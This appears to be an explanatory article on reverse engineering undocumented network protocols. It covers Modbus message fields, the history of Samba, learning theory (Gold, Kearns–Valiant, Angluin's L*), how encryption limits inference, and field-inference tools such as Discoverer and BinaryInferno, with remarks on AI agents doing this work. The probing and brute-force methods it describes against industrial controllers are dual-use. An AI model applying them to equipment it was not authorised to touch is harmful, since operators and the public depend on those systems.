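# AI agents and the reverse engineering of undocumented protocols: capability and security risks

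## What protocol reverse engineering is

Protocol reverse engineering means working out how two machines communicate when no specification is available. A protocol is the set of rules that determine which messages the machines may exchange, in what form and in what order. Many protocols are public, including the one browsers use to request pages from web servers, but others are undocumented because a manufacturer keeps them secret or because malware authors chose not to explain them. An interface is undocumented when the owner of the device or service has not published the rules for communicating with it, so an outsider who wants to use it must first recover them.

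People have reverse engineered protocols by hand for decades, and researchers have been building tools to automate the work since at least 2007. A newer question is how much of it AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading their results, with little or no human direction. If agents can learn to operate equipment that nobody has described to them, attackers need less expertise, and developers who test such agents have to think more carefully about what the agents can reach.

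### Format, meaning and order

*Protocol inference*, the documentation for the inference tool Netzob, treats a protocol as a language. Its vocabulary is the set of valid messages, and its grammar is the set of valid message sequences. Each message is divided into fields, which are runs of bytes that each carry one item, such as a length or a command.

Modbus is a good example because it is small and public. It carries commands and readings in industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines or production lines. A client, such as an operator's computer, sends a request, and a server, such as a pump controller, replies. One kind of request reads registers, the 16-bit memory cells where the controller stores numbers. Over an ordinary network, that request is 12 bytes long. In hexadecimal, with two digits per byte, it might be `00 01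 00 00 00 06 01 03 00 6B 00 03`.

| Bytes | Value | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 00 01 | Transaction number | The server copies it into the reply, so that the client can match the two |
| 3–4 | 00 00 | Protocol number | 0 stands for Modbus |
| 5–6 | 00 06 | Length | Six more bytes follow |
| 7 | 01 | Unit | Which device behind a shared network address |
| 8 | 03 | Function | Read registers |
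| 9–10 | 00 6B | Address | Start at register 108 |
| 11–12 | 00 03 | Quantity | Read three registers |

The first seven bytes are a header, which Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) defines. The other five come from a worked example in Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006). The transaction and unit numbers here are arbitrary. Hexadecimal 6B is 107, but the request reads register 108 because register numbering starts at 1 in the specification and at 0 in the messages. An outsider with only the bytes could easily get the register number wrong by one and never know it.

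In the worked example, the server returns the values 555, 0 and 100. The Modbus specification leaves each vendor to decide what its registers represent, so an engineer who knows the protocol perfectly may still not know whether the 555 in register 108 is a temperature or a tank level. Anyone who wants to cause a particular physical effect needs that information, and recovering the protocol does not provide it.

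A state machine is a model of which messages are accepted at each point of an exchange and what follows them. For a plain read, it needs little more than two states, "waiting" and "answering". The server waits for a request, checks it, and sends either the data or an error reply, which consists of the function number with 128 added and a code for the reason. Even in Modbus, though, the response can depend on earlier messages. On serial lines, a client can put a device into a listen-only mode, in which the device ignores everything except a command to restart its communications. A read request that worked a minute earlier then gets no reply, and the reason can't be found in the request itself. In protocols that require a login before anything else, responses depend on earlier messages throughout.

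A protocol with a public specification can still have undocumented parts. Anyone can get the current Modbus specification from the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* page, but Modbus-IDA set aside two ranges of function codes for vendors to define themselves, so a controller can implement standard Modbus and also accept a dozen commands that appear in no public document.

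### Who does the work, and what it costs

Some people reverse engineer protocols so that their software can work with someone else's. Others do it to study malware such as botnets, which are collections of infected machines that take orders from a remote attacker. Defenders who know the format of the orders can recognise them in traffic. Intrusion detection systems, which scan a network for signs of attack, also need the format, since they cannot single out an abnormal command without knowing where it sits in the message. *A Survey of Automatic Protocol Reverse Engineering Approaches, Methods, and Tools* (Sija, Goo and colleagues, 2018) lists all these uses along with fuzzing, which means sending a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks. Fuzzing works better when the inputs respect the format. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BinPRE*, passed the formats that their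 tool had inferred to a fuzzer and found a previously unknown vulnerability. Attackers also want the format so that they can find vulnerabilities, and no technical feature of the work distinguishes theirs from a defender's.

The usual example of how long protocol reverse engineering takes by hand is Samba, a free program that lets Unix machines share files with Windows machines. Samba implements SMB, a protocol that Barry Feigenbaum invented at IBM in 1983 and Microsoft later extended, keeping some of its additions secret. Tridgell (2003), in *How Samba was written*, described the methods he and his colleagues had used over 12 years. *Discoverer*, a 2007 paper by Cui, Kannan and Wang on an early automatic tool, cited the 12 years as the time needed to do the job by hand, and Sija and colleagues repeated the figure.

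Twelve years is a loose measure, because the team spent that time writing and extending an entire file server while the protocol itself kept growing. Tridgell, in *Myths About Samba*, dates the first release to January 1992, so a useful part of the protocol was working almost from the start. The team also had public documents to work from, which Tridgell lists first among its methods, though they were incomplete and in places wrong. Still, the work was unfinished after 12 years, and it took an antitrust case to get the rest of the protocol. In December 2007, a non-profit foundation signed an agreement to receive Microsoft's protocol documentation, which the European Commission had ordered the company to make available to competitors (Samba, 2007).

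Cui and colleagues also mention that when Yahoo changed its messenger protocol, a working open-source client sometimes came a month after the official one. So people who already know most of a protocol can need only weeks to work out a change. Any claim that a machine has done "years of work" in an afternoon depends heavily on whether it worked out a whole protocol or only a change to a known one.

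### Three sources of evidence

Tridgell explains the basic method by imagining someone who learns French by sitting in a café and taking notes. A customer says something, coffee arrives, and after enough repetitions the listener knows the word for coffee. The notes correspond to a network trace, which is a recording of network messages. Working out a protocol from recorded traffic alone is called passive inference.

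Suppose an analyst has a thousand recorded Modbus read requests with their replies. The transaction number gives itself away, because every reply repeats it. The length field is harder. The tool of Cui and colleagues looks for lengths by comparing pairs of messages: if one is four bytes longer than the other, then a length field in it should hold a number larger by four. But every read request is 12 bytes long and the field always holds 6, so among the requests the test has nothing to work on. And if the operator only ever reads low-numbered registers, byte 9 is always zero and looks like a constant that has nothing to do with byte 10. Both problems would disappear with more varied traffic, which Jiang and colleagues describe as usually difficult to obtain. (Encryption can take away even this much.)

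Probing means sending messages to a running system and learning from its replies. Tridgell compares it to learning a language in a café, where a listener hears only the words customers happen to use and has to step on the waiter's toe to learn the rude ones. The Samba team asked servers for files that did not exist and noted the errors. Later they wrote a program that tried all of the roughly 64,000 possible values of a command number and recorded which ones drew a reply other than "not implemented". When the server accepted an unknown command, they used commands they already understood to check what had changed, such as a file's size or date. Probing is far more informative than listening, but it is also riskier because the system may act on the message. For example, some Modbus functions write to registers instead of reading them, so guessing a function may switch on a motor.

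The remaining source is the program that sends or receives the messages, and learning from its code is called program analysis. An analyst can run the program on a message and record which instructions touch which bytes. If the program loads bytes 9 and 10 together as a single number, they very probably form one field, regardless of what the traffic contained. However, Jiang and colleagues show an implementation of DNP3, another industrial protocol, that checks the two bytes of a single opening field one at a time, so older tools split the field in two. The analyst also needs a copy of the program, which may be inside a locked controller or on somebody else's server.

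Tridgell uses "reverse engineering" only for this last method. He objects to the term for Samba and prefers "network analysis" or "protocol analysis". Researchers, however, use "protocol reverse engineering" for all three methods, and in that sense Samba is the classic example.

### What an agent adds

The 2007 tool follows the same steps whatever the traffic looks like. It splits messages into pieces, groups similar messages, and merges groups that turn out to be alike. A tool that contains a language model can still work this way. *SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose fields and their meanings, but the surrounding code sets the order of the steps. It traces the program, finds the fields, labels them, and repeats the process until the result stops changing.

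An agent chooses its own next step, which the older tools left to the human. Given those thousand read requests, it might notice that the length never varies, search the recording for longer messages, find none, and turn to the vendor's software instead. Samba's developers worked in roughly this way, watching network traffic until they stopped learning from it and then sending queries of their own. Choosing which experiment to do next was a large part of their skill.

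An agent also brings knowledge of other protocols. Xu and colleagues argue that models learn recurring structures from their training text, such as a length field placed directly before the data it measures. Designers of earlier tools had to code these conventions by hand, a few at a time. Researchers can also give a model more protocol knowledge at run time. The survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists a system by Yang and colleagues that supplies such knowledge from several sources, along with raw data from a proprietary industrial protocol.

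This second advantage makes agents hard to test. A model that has read the Modbus specification can recognise the twelve bytes without inferring anything from them, so success on Modbus may be very weak evidence of success on a protocol that no one has written about. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a benchmark that tries to avoid this problem. It uses an invented protocol, replaces the constants that identify standard encryption with new ones, and includes many working features that do not affect the score. The agent gets a few partial recordings and a copy of the program from which names that would help a reader have been removed.

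### Scoring a guess

Most experiments report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a tool's guesses that are right) and recall (the share of the true items that it found). For field detection, the items are usually the boundaries between fields.

The Modbus request has seven fields and so six internal boundaries, after bytes 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Suppose a tool proposes cuts after bytes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. It has run the unit and the function together, split the address, and stuck the address's second half onto the quantity. Four of its five cuts are right, and it found four of the six true ones:

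- precision = 4/5 = 0.80
- recall = 4/6 ≈ 0.67
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

For comparison, a tool that simply cuts the message after every byte proposes eleven boundaries, six of them correct, for a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. An F1 in the low 0.70s is therefore close to worthless on a message made of short fields.

Both tools score lower when whole fields are counted instead of boundaries. The first tool proposed six fields and got three of the seven true fields exactly right (transaction, protocol and length), for an F1 of 0.46. The tool that cuts everywhere drops to 0.21. Xu and colleagues raise this difference in criticizing the scoring in *BinPRE*, which also gives credit for the start and end of the message, where no tool can go wrong. Including those raises the first tool's boundary score from 0.73 to 0.80. The counting rule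 is one likely reason BinPRE scores 0.86 in its own paper and 0.39 in theirs on the same eight protocols, although the messages also differed. F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same counting rule.

A separate F1 score measures how well a tool infers what fields mean. Xu and colleagues took from *BinPRE* a list of six field functions that includes length, command and checksum but has no entry for an address or a quantity. In their Modbus data, only 100 of 378 fields have a function label. A tool could therefore get a perfect score without identifying which bytes select the register. Neither F1 score measures message order, so a tool with perfect scores on both might still fail to determine which message to send first.

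## Theory: what watching and questioning can establish

Most of the relevant theory concerns message order, which neither F1 score measures. It assumes that someone has already sorted the messages into a fixed list of types, such as "log in" and "read". A conversation is then a string of types, and the conversations that a device accepts form a language. The language is regular if a finite state machine can separate the accepted strings from all others. Theorists study whether a learner can recover that machine, and how much data, computing time or questioning it takes. The limits they have proved apply to a person, a 2007 tool and an AI agent, because the proofs assume almost nothing about how the learner works.

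### Learning from accepted conversations

The best-known limit comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 study of a learner that sees only accepted strings. In the setup described by Johnson (2004) in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, the learner receives an endless series of strings from one language, in any order, with every string of the language appearing at least once. After each string, it guesses the language. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes afterward, though it need not be able to detect when this has happened. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the strings.

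Gold proved that the class of regular languages is not learnable in this way. A hypothetical family of controllers that accept a login followed by some reads shows why. One model allows one read per session, another allows up to two, another up to three, and so on without end, and one model has no limit. An observer who has watched sessions of up to 40 reads could guess that the limit is 40, but would be wrong if there is no limit. If the observer instead guesses that there is no limit and the true limit is 40, no accepted session will expose the mistake, because an unlimited controller would accept all of them too.

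The proof uses this to construct, for any learner, a sequence of sessions on which it fails. The sequence starts with sessions from the one-read model and continues until the learner settles on that model. (If it never does, it has already failed on the one-read model.) The sequence then adds sessions with two reads until the learner settles on the two-read model, and continues up the series. The learner cannot detect a switch from the earlier sessions, since each model accepts everything that the smaller ones accept. If the learner revises its answer forever, the whole sequence comes from the unlimited model and the learner never settles on it. If it stops revising, its final answer is wrong for the model producing the sessions at that point.

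Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the languages in the class relate to one another, not from how complicated any of them is. A class containing only one language is trivially learnable, by a learner that always names that language. An infinite class is also learnable if no two of its languages share a string, because a single string then identifies the language. Better memory or cleverer biases don't make an unlearnable class learnable, because the proof covers every possible rule for turning data into guesses. A learner can succeed only on a smaller class that leaves out the combinations of languages causing the difficulty.

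The result changes if each string arrives with a label, "accepted" or "refused". Fisman (2018), in the survey *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, reports that Gold found the regular languages learnable from such labelled strings. The learner lists all state machines from the smallest upwards and always picks the first one that agrees with the data so far. The data eventually rule out every wrong machine listed before the right one.

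A network trace contains some labels, because devices send error replies. But a working client rarely sends anything the device would refuse, so refusals are few and mostly accidental. An observer may never see what happens on the 41st read, whereas Gold's setting guarantees that every string eventually appears.

### Finding the smallest machine

In practice the learner has a finite recording, and infinitely many state machines are consistent with it. One of them has a separate path for each recorded conversation and rejects everything else, which makes it useless for prediction. Learners therefore usually look for the smallest machine that is consistent with the data.

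Gold proved in 1978 that this search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every possible sample. Fisman states the result more exactly. Given a labelled sample and a number n, deciding whether a machine with n states agrees with the sample is NP-complete.

A special case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a device accepts many different opening messages, and the recording shows that some follow-up works after opening A but fails after opening B. Then A and B must lead to different states. Other follow-ups separate other pairs, so the recording amounts to a list of pairs of openings that can't lead to the same state. Finding the fewest states that fit the recording is the same problem as scheduling exams in the fewest time slots when some pairs of exams have students in common. This is graph colouring, a standard NP-hard problem, and any pattern of clashes can be written as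 a recording of this kind.

Trying every machine in order of size is impractical even for small machines. A formula that Fisman quotes gives about 5 × 10^93 machines with ten states and ten message types. Programs do better by treating the task as a set of constraints. Each recorded beginning of a conversation gets a state number, two beginnings with the same number must still share a number after the same next message, and an accepted conversation may not end in the same state as a refused one. Another method, which Fisman also describes, starts from a machine that stores every accepted conversation and merges states as long as no refused conversation becomes acceptable. It runs in polynomial time, which means no faster growth than some fixed power of the input size. The resulting machine agrees with the data but may not be the smallest that does.

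So the hardness result is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A bigger problem is that the smallest machine consistent with a recording may be wrong. If the recording contains no refusals, that machine has a single state and accepts everything, including reads without a login.

### Settling for prediction

A learner could try to predict which conversations the device will accept without finding the machine itself, for example by using a neural network with no identifiable states. Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that this prediction problem can also be hard.

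Kearns and Valiant studied a learner that gets labelled strings drawn at random and must predict the labels of new strings from the same source. It only has to do slightly better than a coin flip, and its prediction rule may take any form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. They proved that a polynomial-time learner that managed this for every state machine of moderate size could also be used to break the RSA cipher, factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4), and recognise quadratic residues (numbers that are perfect squares modulo such a product). The machines accept only strings of one fixed length, so the difficulty does not come from loops or endless sessions.

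The argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In a public-key cipher such as RSA, anyone can encrypt, so an eavesdropper can encrypt messages of her choice and collect as many examples of ciphertext paired with plaintext as she likes. If she could learn to decrypt from these examples, she could read other people's messages. Yet decryption is a fairly simple computation for someone who has the key. Kearns and Valiant made it simpler by adding some precomputed powers of the ciphertext to each example, which does not weaken the cipher. A Boolean formula of moderate size can do the remaining computation, and an earlier result extends the hardness of learning from formulae to state machines.

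The theorem depends on the assumption that these number problems are hard. It is also a worst-case result, so although some small state machines contain the equivalent of a cipher, a pump controller's login procedure may not.

### Learning by asking

Kearns and Valiant also observed that a learner is more powerful when it can choose its own examples, because Dana Angluin had already found a fast algorithm for that case. Her algorithm, L* (1987), uses two kinds of question. A membership question asks whether the language contains a particular string. An equivalence question asks whether a complete state machine is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a string that the machine classifies incorrectly. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop in which the learner builds a machine from membership questions, asks whether it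 is right, uses any counterexample to extend its data, and repeats.

L* relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, under which two histories lead a state machine to the same state exactly when no continuation distinguishes them. The learner therefore keeps a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns, and looks for rows that differ.

An invented controller handles two kinds of message, H for "hello" and K for "key", and is ready exactly when the last two messages were H and then K. It has three states: locked, greeted (the last message was H) and ready. The learner is given the two messages but not the rule. For each membership question, the learner restarts the controller, sends a sequence of messages, and checks whether the controller is ready.

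The learner first asks about the empty sequence, H alone and K alone, and the answer is no each time. Since all histories look alike so far, its first guess is a one-state machine that is never ready. The equivalence question returns the counterexample HK. The learner adds H and HK to its histories and tries each possible next message after them, which takes four more membership questions: HK, HH, HKH and HKK. The answer is yes only for HK.

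The empty sequence and H still look the same, since neither leaves the controller ready. But adding K makes the controller ready after H and not after the empty sequence, so the two must lead to different states. The learner therefore tries K as a continuation after every history. Three of the seven results are already known, and each of the other four takes one question.

| Sent after a restart | Ready? | Ready after one more K? | State |
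|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | locked |
| H | no | yes | greeted |
| HK | yes | no | ready |
| K | no | no | locked |
| HH | no | yes | greeted |
| HKH | no | yes | greeted |
| HKK | no | no | locked |

The table has three different patterns of answers, so the new guess has three states. The transitions come from matching rows. For example, HKK has the same pattern as the empty sequence, so a K sent to a ready controller locks it. A second equivalence question confirms the guess. The whole process takes 11 membership questions and two equivalence questions.

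For a machine with n states, L* needs at most n equivalence questions, because each counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state. The number of membership questions is polynomial in the numbers of states and message types and the length of the longest counterexample. With a later refinement to how L* handles counterexamples, learning a machine with ten states and ten message types takes at most about 1,140 membership questions if no counterexample is longer than 16 messages.

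A bound that is polynomial in the number of states can still be large. A controller with twelve independent on/off settings that all affect its replies already has 4,096 states. Describing it as several small machines running side by side would be much shorter, but Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, if the same number problems are hard, no polynomial-time method can learn to predict such combinations in general, even with membership questions.

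### The question a device cannot answer

A learner can ask membership questions of a real device whenever it can send the device messages and reset it to its starting state. Even that isn't guaranteed, because a stray message can put a Modbus device into listen-only mode, and some devices lock an account after a few failed logins and keep it locked after a restart.

Equivalence questions, however, cannot be put to a device directly, because no message asks a pump controller whether a state diagram is correct. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) calls the requirement for such questions an "impossibility" for practitioners. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts that Moore showed membership questions alone cannot identify the right machine in finite time. Angluin later showed that they can if the learner knows how many states the machine has,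 but the number of questions may then grow exponentially with the number of states.

The usual substitute is testing, in which the learner sends many sequences and checks that the device responds as predicted. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite set of tests, there is a machine that differs from the guess but passes all of them. For example, if the longest test has 50 messages, a device could match the guess for 50 messages and behave differently on the 51st.

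Tests can guarantee that a learned model is correct if the learner assumes a limit on the device's number of states. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the classic result, the W-method, which produces a test set of polynomial size. Any device that passes these tests and has no more states than the learner's model must behave identically to the model on every input. The method can allow for k extra states, but according to *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, the test set then grows as the number of message types to the power k. With ten message types, allowing for six extra states multiplies the work by about a million. The limit is also hard to justify, because an outsider usually has no good way of knowing how many states a vendor's firmware has.

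Random tests need no such assumption but give a weaker guarantee. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares them with equivalence questions. If a guess is wrong on more than 1% of the sequences a tester draws from, the chance that 459 random draws all agree with it is less than 1%. A few hundred successful tests are therefore decent evidence that a guess is mostly right about that kind of sequence, but very poor evidence that it is right about rare ones.

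The standard example is a combination lock, a device that does something special only after one particular sequence of n symbols from an alphabet of k, and responds to every wrong sequence in the same way. Each failure rules out only the sequence just tried, so finding the right one can take k^n attempts. A four-digit decimal code has 10,000 possibilities, and 459 random guesses would miss the right one about 96% of the time. An eight-byte sequence has 256^8 possibilities, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all at a million attempts a second would take about 585,000 years.

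The lock is a small state machine with about one state per symbol, and a single counterexample to the guess "nothing special ever happens" would reveal the whole combination. Most of the difficulty also disappears if the device reveals anything about a partly correct guess. If it shows after each symbol whether that symbol was right, four digits take at most 40 attempts and eight bytes at most 2,048. Short locks can be opened by trying every combination. The Samba team's scan of roughly 64,000 command numbers was in effect a search through a two-byte lock, and it worked.

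### What encryption and authentication hide

Encryption hides the content of messages from anyone without the key. Kearns and Valiant explain the clearest case, the one-time pad, in which the sender combines each bit of the message with a secret random bit. Each encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the content, however much computing power she has. Everyday ciphers use short keys and rely on the eavesdropper having limited computing power. In both cases, a passive learner cannot see field boundaries, and reading more specifications will not help it.

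Encryption leaves some information visible. If it adds a fixed number of bytes, an encrypted Modbus reply still grows by two bytes for every register read, unless the software pads all messages to a common size. An observer could work out how many registers the client reads, though not which ones or what they contain. The observer can also see when messages are sent. A request every second looks like routine monitoring, and an extra message of a different size at six in the morning may be an operator starting a pump. The network needs addresses to deliver messages, so the observer can also see which machines are communicating, or at least which relays they use.

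Message authentication lets a receiver reject forged messages. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the tags differ. The content may remain readable, so a passive learner could recover every field and still be unable to send an acceptable command. An ordinary checksum doesn't give this protection, because anyone who works out the formula can compute it.

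A learner without the key would have to guess the tag for each new message. An eight-byte tag has 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and a correct tag for "read register 108" doesn't work for "write register 108". The device rejects all the learner's own messages in the same way, so L* would end with a one-state machine that accepts nothing, like the first guess about the invented controller. Replaying an old message with its tag may still work if the protocol has no counter or time stamp to show that the message is old.

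This changes when the analyst controls one end of the connection. The program there handles messages in readable form before encrypting or after decrypting them, and an analyst who owns the device or has a copy of the client can watch it do so. The program also holds the key or has access to it. Even if the key is in a chip that does not release it, the client may produce valid tags for messages the analyst gets it to send. So encryption can prevent passive inference on somebody else's network but do little to stop the same analyst from learning the protocol on their own equipment. If each device has its own key, though, knowing the protocol does not give the analyst the keys to other people's devices.

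### Do shared conventions get around the limits?

Most of these results describe the worst case, but designers of devices such as pump controllers don't set out to create one. They copy what they know, and a well-read learner expects the usual patterns. Johnson's point about classes suggests that this should matter, because what a learner can achieve depends on which alternatives it has to rule out.

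Knowing common conventions can greatly narrow the search for a checksum's settings. A 16-bit cyclic redundancy check, a common type of checksum, has three 16-bit settings, which gives about 2.8 × 10^14 combinations, but published protocols use only a few dozen of them. A learner that knows those can try them all on one recorded message, and a wrong one will match only about once in 65,536 times. When all the recorded messages have the same length, a change in one setting can exactly cancel a change in another, so tens of thousands of combinations fit the recording but give different checksums for longer messages. The published combination among them is very probably the right one, unless the vendor changed it on purpose.

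Conventions may also supply the list of message types, which L* requires as an input. A 12-byte message has about 8 × 10^28 possible values, too many for any learner to ask about each one. The state machines that researchers have learned for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, are small. The benchmark models in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* have 6 to 16 states and 8 to 11 inputs. They are small partly because people chose the message types by hand and wrote software to turn each type into valid bytes. An agent that recognises a familiar design could plausibly do that preparation itself, which may well help more than any reduction in the number of questions.

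Conventions don't help in guessing a well-chosen secret, such as a random eight-byte key, because it has no typical value. They can help in guessing a factory password, which does have typical values. A secret's strength therefore depends on how it was chosen as well as on its length.

The reply is also weaker against Gold's 1967 theorem than it first appears. Johnson points out that a learner's biases don't help if the class it faces still has the troublesome structure, and real protocols include sessions with limits and sessions without. Every real counter has a maximum, which makes the class finite and therefore learnable, but with a 32-bit counter the observer might need to see a session of more than four billion reads to be sure.

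Conventions mostly help a learner choose which guesses to try first. For ordinary parts of a protocol, that may be nearly as good as knowing the answer. The risk is that the learner will miss unconventional features because it never thinks to test for them. A model of a controller that contains only the standard Modbus functions will pass every test built from standard functions, even if the vendor has added others. The learner will find the added functions only if it sends unexpected function codes, happens to see the functions in use, or reads the code that handles them.

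## Experiments with recorded traffic and with the receiving program

L* and similar algorithms need a list of message types to start. For more than twenty years, researchers have built tools that try to produce such a list from raw bytes and to find the fields inside each type. Some tools read recorded traffic, and others watch a program while it processes messages. The main tools from 2004 to 2024 use no language model, so their results show how much of the work computers could do before agents were used for it.

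### Aligning similar messages

Protocol Informatics, a software framework from 2004, aligns the bytes of messages the way biologists align DNA. Packet Storm, a site that distributes security software, describes the framework's sole purpose as finding fields in unknown or poorly documented formats. To compare two strands of DNA, biologists write one above the other and insert gaps until as many letters as possible line up. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm finds the best arrangement for a given set of scores for matches, mismatches and gaps. In the aligned messages, a position where every message has the same byte probably belongs to the fixed part of the format, and a position where the bytes vary probably holds data.

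Tools of this kind also use alignment to sort messages into types, grouping the ones that line up well. *NETPLIER* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the industrial protocol DNP3 in which this sorting goes wrong. A device sends responses to requests and also "unsolicited" responses, which it sends without a request. Byte 13, the first byte of the fourth group below, is 81 for a response to a request and 82 for an unsolicited response.

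| Message | Type | Bytes, in groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unsolicited | `05640A44 03000400 7CAEE6F7 8210004F BD` |
| B | Response | `05640A44 03000400 7CAEE7C1 8100003B DB` |
| C | Unsolicited | `05644C44 03000400 D86BCCF3 82000033 010701E2 437D87FF 0002F8C3` |

Messages A and B agree in 11 of 17 byte positions. A and C agree in only 9, and C has 11 more bytes with no counterpart in A, so alignment groups A with B even though A and C are the same type. This happens partly because byte 3 gives the length and bytes 9 and 10 are a checksum of the bytes before them, so a single difference in length produces three mismatches. Byte 13, which identifies the type, counts as only one match. Netzob, which relies on alignment, sorted eight such messages into two groups and mixed the types in both.

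Cui and colleagues had already concluded that alignment suits messages with similar contents better than messages with the same format. A field of variable length can push everything after it out of line, and good scores for gaps and mismatches are hard to choose. The analyst must also decide how similar two messages have to be to share a group. Ye and colleagues point out that the best threshold differs between protocols and is hard to calculate without already knowing the right groups. Esoul and Walkinshaw note in *Using Segment-Based Alignment to Extract Packet Structures from Network Traces* that alignment is nevertheless common.

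### Sorting messages by type

Discoverer, a 2007 tool by Cui and colleagues, first divides each message into stretches of text and single non-text bytes, then groups messages in which these appear in the same order. It reads each group from left to right, looking for a field whose value determines the format of everything after it, as the function byte does in Modbus. Such a field must take only a few different values, and splitting the group by those values must produce subgroups with different formats. When Discoverer finds one, it splits the group and continues searching further along the message. This process divides many message types among several groups, so Discoverer finally aligns the inferred formats with one another and merges those that match.

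Cui and colleagues tested the tool on traffic from a busy company network. The protocols were HTTP, which carries web pages; RPC, which lets a program run functions on another computer; and SMB, the file-sharing protocol that Samba implements.

| Protocol | Messages | Messages covered | True formats present | True formats found | Formats inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | 5,950,453 | 99.8% | 2,696 | 865 | 3,926 |
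| RPC | 351,818 | 96.8% | 50 | 18 | 33 |
| SMB | 3,818,267 | 95.3% | 301 | 130 | 679 |

The tool infers more formats than the number of true formats it finds because it often describes the same one several times. For HTTP, the count of true formats is also inflated, since headers can come in any order and each order counts as a separate format.

Cui and colleagues also measured how many groups contained messages of only one true format. Before merging, the share was about 90% for HTTP and 94% for RPC, but only 57% for SMB. They took the true formats from Ethereal, a program that decodes known protocols. After checking by hand, they concluded that Ethereal had labelled identical SMB messages differently, and they estimated the corrected SMB figure at above 90%. The correction is plausible, but the people who made it had also built the tool they were testing.

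Discoverer covered more than 95% of the messages but missed more than half of the formats, because a few formats account for most of the traffic and the tool drops any group of fewer than 20 messages. That is good enough for recognising ordinary traffic. However, the tool would probably miss a command that operators use once a year, perhaps to replace a controller's firmware, and an attacker might care more about that command than about routine read commands.

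None of these measures tests whether the tool finds the fields. Discoverer treats every non-text byte as a separate unit, so it would split the Modbus read request after every byte. That strategy scores 0.71 on boundaries without any analysis of the message format.

Discoverer can also mistake binary data for text. Bytes 2 to 4 of message C are the codes for the letters "dLD", and the tool treats three letters in a row as text. In A and B, the middle byte is a line break instead, so the tool separates C from A at the first step. Ye and colleagues report that it sorted the eight DNP3 messages into four groups, each containing only one type, when there should have been two groups.

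NetPlier focuses on finding the field that gives a message's type. It aligns all the messages at once to list possible fields, then treats each in turn as the type field and groups the messages by its value. If the guess is right, the messages in a group should resemble one another, and requests of one type should get replies of one type. NetPlier combines such clues into a probability for each field and picks the most likely. On ten protocols, it scored 100% for homogeneity (each group contains only one type) and 97.9% for completeness (messages of the same type are in the same group). The best earlier tools reached about 92% and 52.3%.

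NetPlier sorts messages almost perfectly but is much worse at finding the field boundaries within them. *BinaryInferno* (Chandler, Wick and Fisher, 2023) tested it on ten binary protocols and reported an average precision of 0.29 and recall of 0.75 for boundaries, so about seven in ten of the boundaries it proposed were wrong.

### Testing for lengths, times and counters

BinaryInferno, the tool of Chandler and colleagues, runs many small tests, each for one kind of field. Their example has three messages:

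- `01 00 0D 60 A6 7A ED 05 41 50 50 4C 45`
- `01 00 0E 60 A6 7A F9 06 4F 52 41 4E 47 45`
- `01 00 11 60 A6 7B 05 04 50 4C 55 4D 04 50 45 41 52`

The messages are 13, 14 and 17 bytes long, and bytes 2 and 3 hold those numbers, so they are very likely a length field. Bytes 4 to 7 can be read as seconds since the start of 1970. They give three times on 20 May 2021, which the analyst can check against the approximate time of the recording. The tool accepts times up to a day before or after the recording, but for a one-hour recording a random four-byte value would still pass only about once in 24,000 times. The remaining bytes hold words, each preceded by its length: APPLE in the first message, ORANGE in the second, and PLUM and PEAR in the third.

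The tests can conflict. The test for decimal numbers accepts bytes 5 to 8, which would give three plausible values close together, but those bytes overlap the time field and the next length field. BinaryInferno resolves these conflicts by choosing the combination of fields that accounts for the most data, and here it chooses correctly.

For fields that fit no known kind, the tool measures how much each byte varies and puts a boundary where the variation changes. Cui and colleagues had considered such frequency tests and rejected them as unreliable. Their example is a two-byte process number that an operating system assigns in order. The second byte changes with each new process and the first only once every 256 processes, so a test of variation may split the number in two. Recognizing a counter also requires a recording long enough to show it rising, and in a short recording the level of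 a filling tank looks much like a counter.

NEMESYS, a tool from 2018, examines each message on its own and infers field boundaries from the byte values. Neighbouring fields often look alike, which makes the boundary between them hard to detect. In the Modbus request, for example, the boundary between the protocol number and the length falls between two zero bytes.

For the top-level formats of the ten protocols, BinaryInferno's boundaries had an average precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.73, compared with 0.31 and 0.44 for NEMESYS and 0.57 and 0.42 for Netzob. Chandler and colleagues also gave the tools random bytes, which contain no fields. BinaryInferno proposed no boundaries, while the other tools had false boundary rates as high as 45%. This test is useful because an analyst who can't recognize false boundaries may spend days studying structure that doesn't exist.

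BinaryInferno's main limitation is that it assumes all the messages share a format, or at least a header, so someone has to sort them first. When Jiang and colleagues ran it on mixed messages from eight protocols, its average F1 for boundaries was 0.35. The average is low partly because it scored 0 on HTTP, FTP and TFTP, the first two of which are text protocols that it was not designed for. But it still averaged only 0.57 on the other five.

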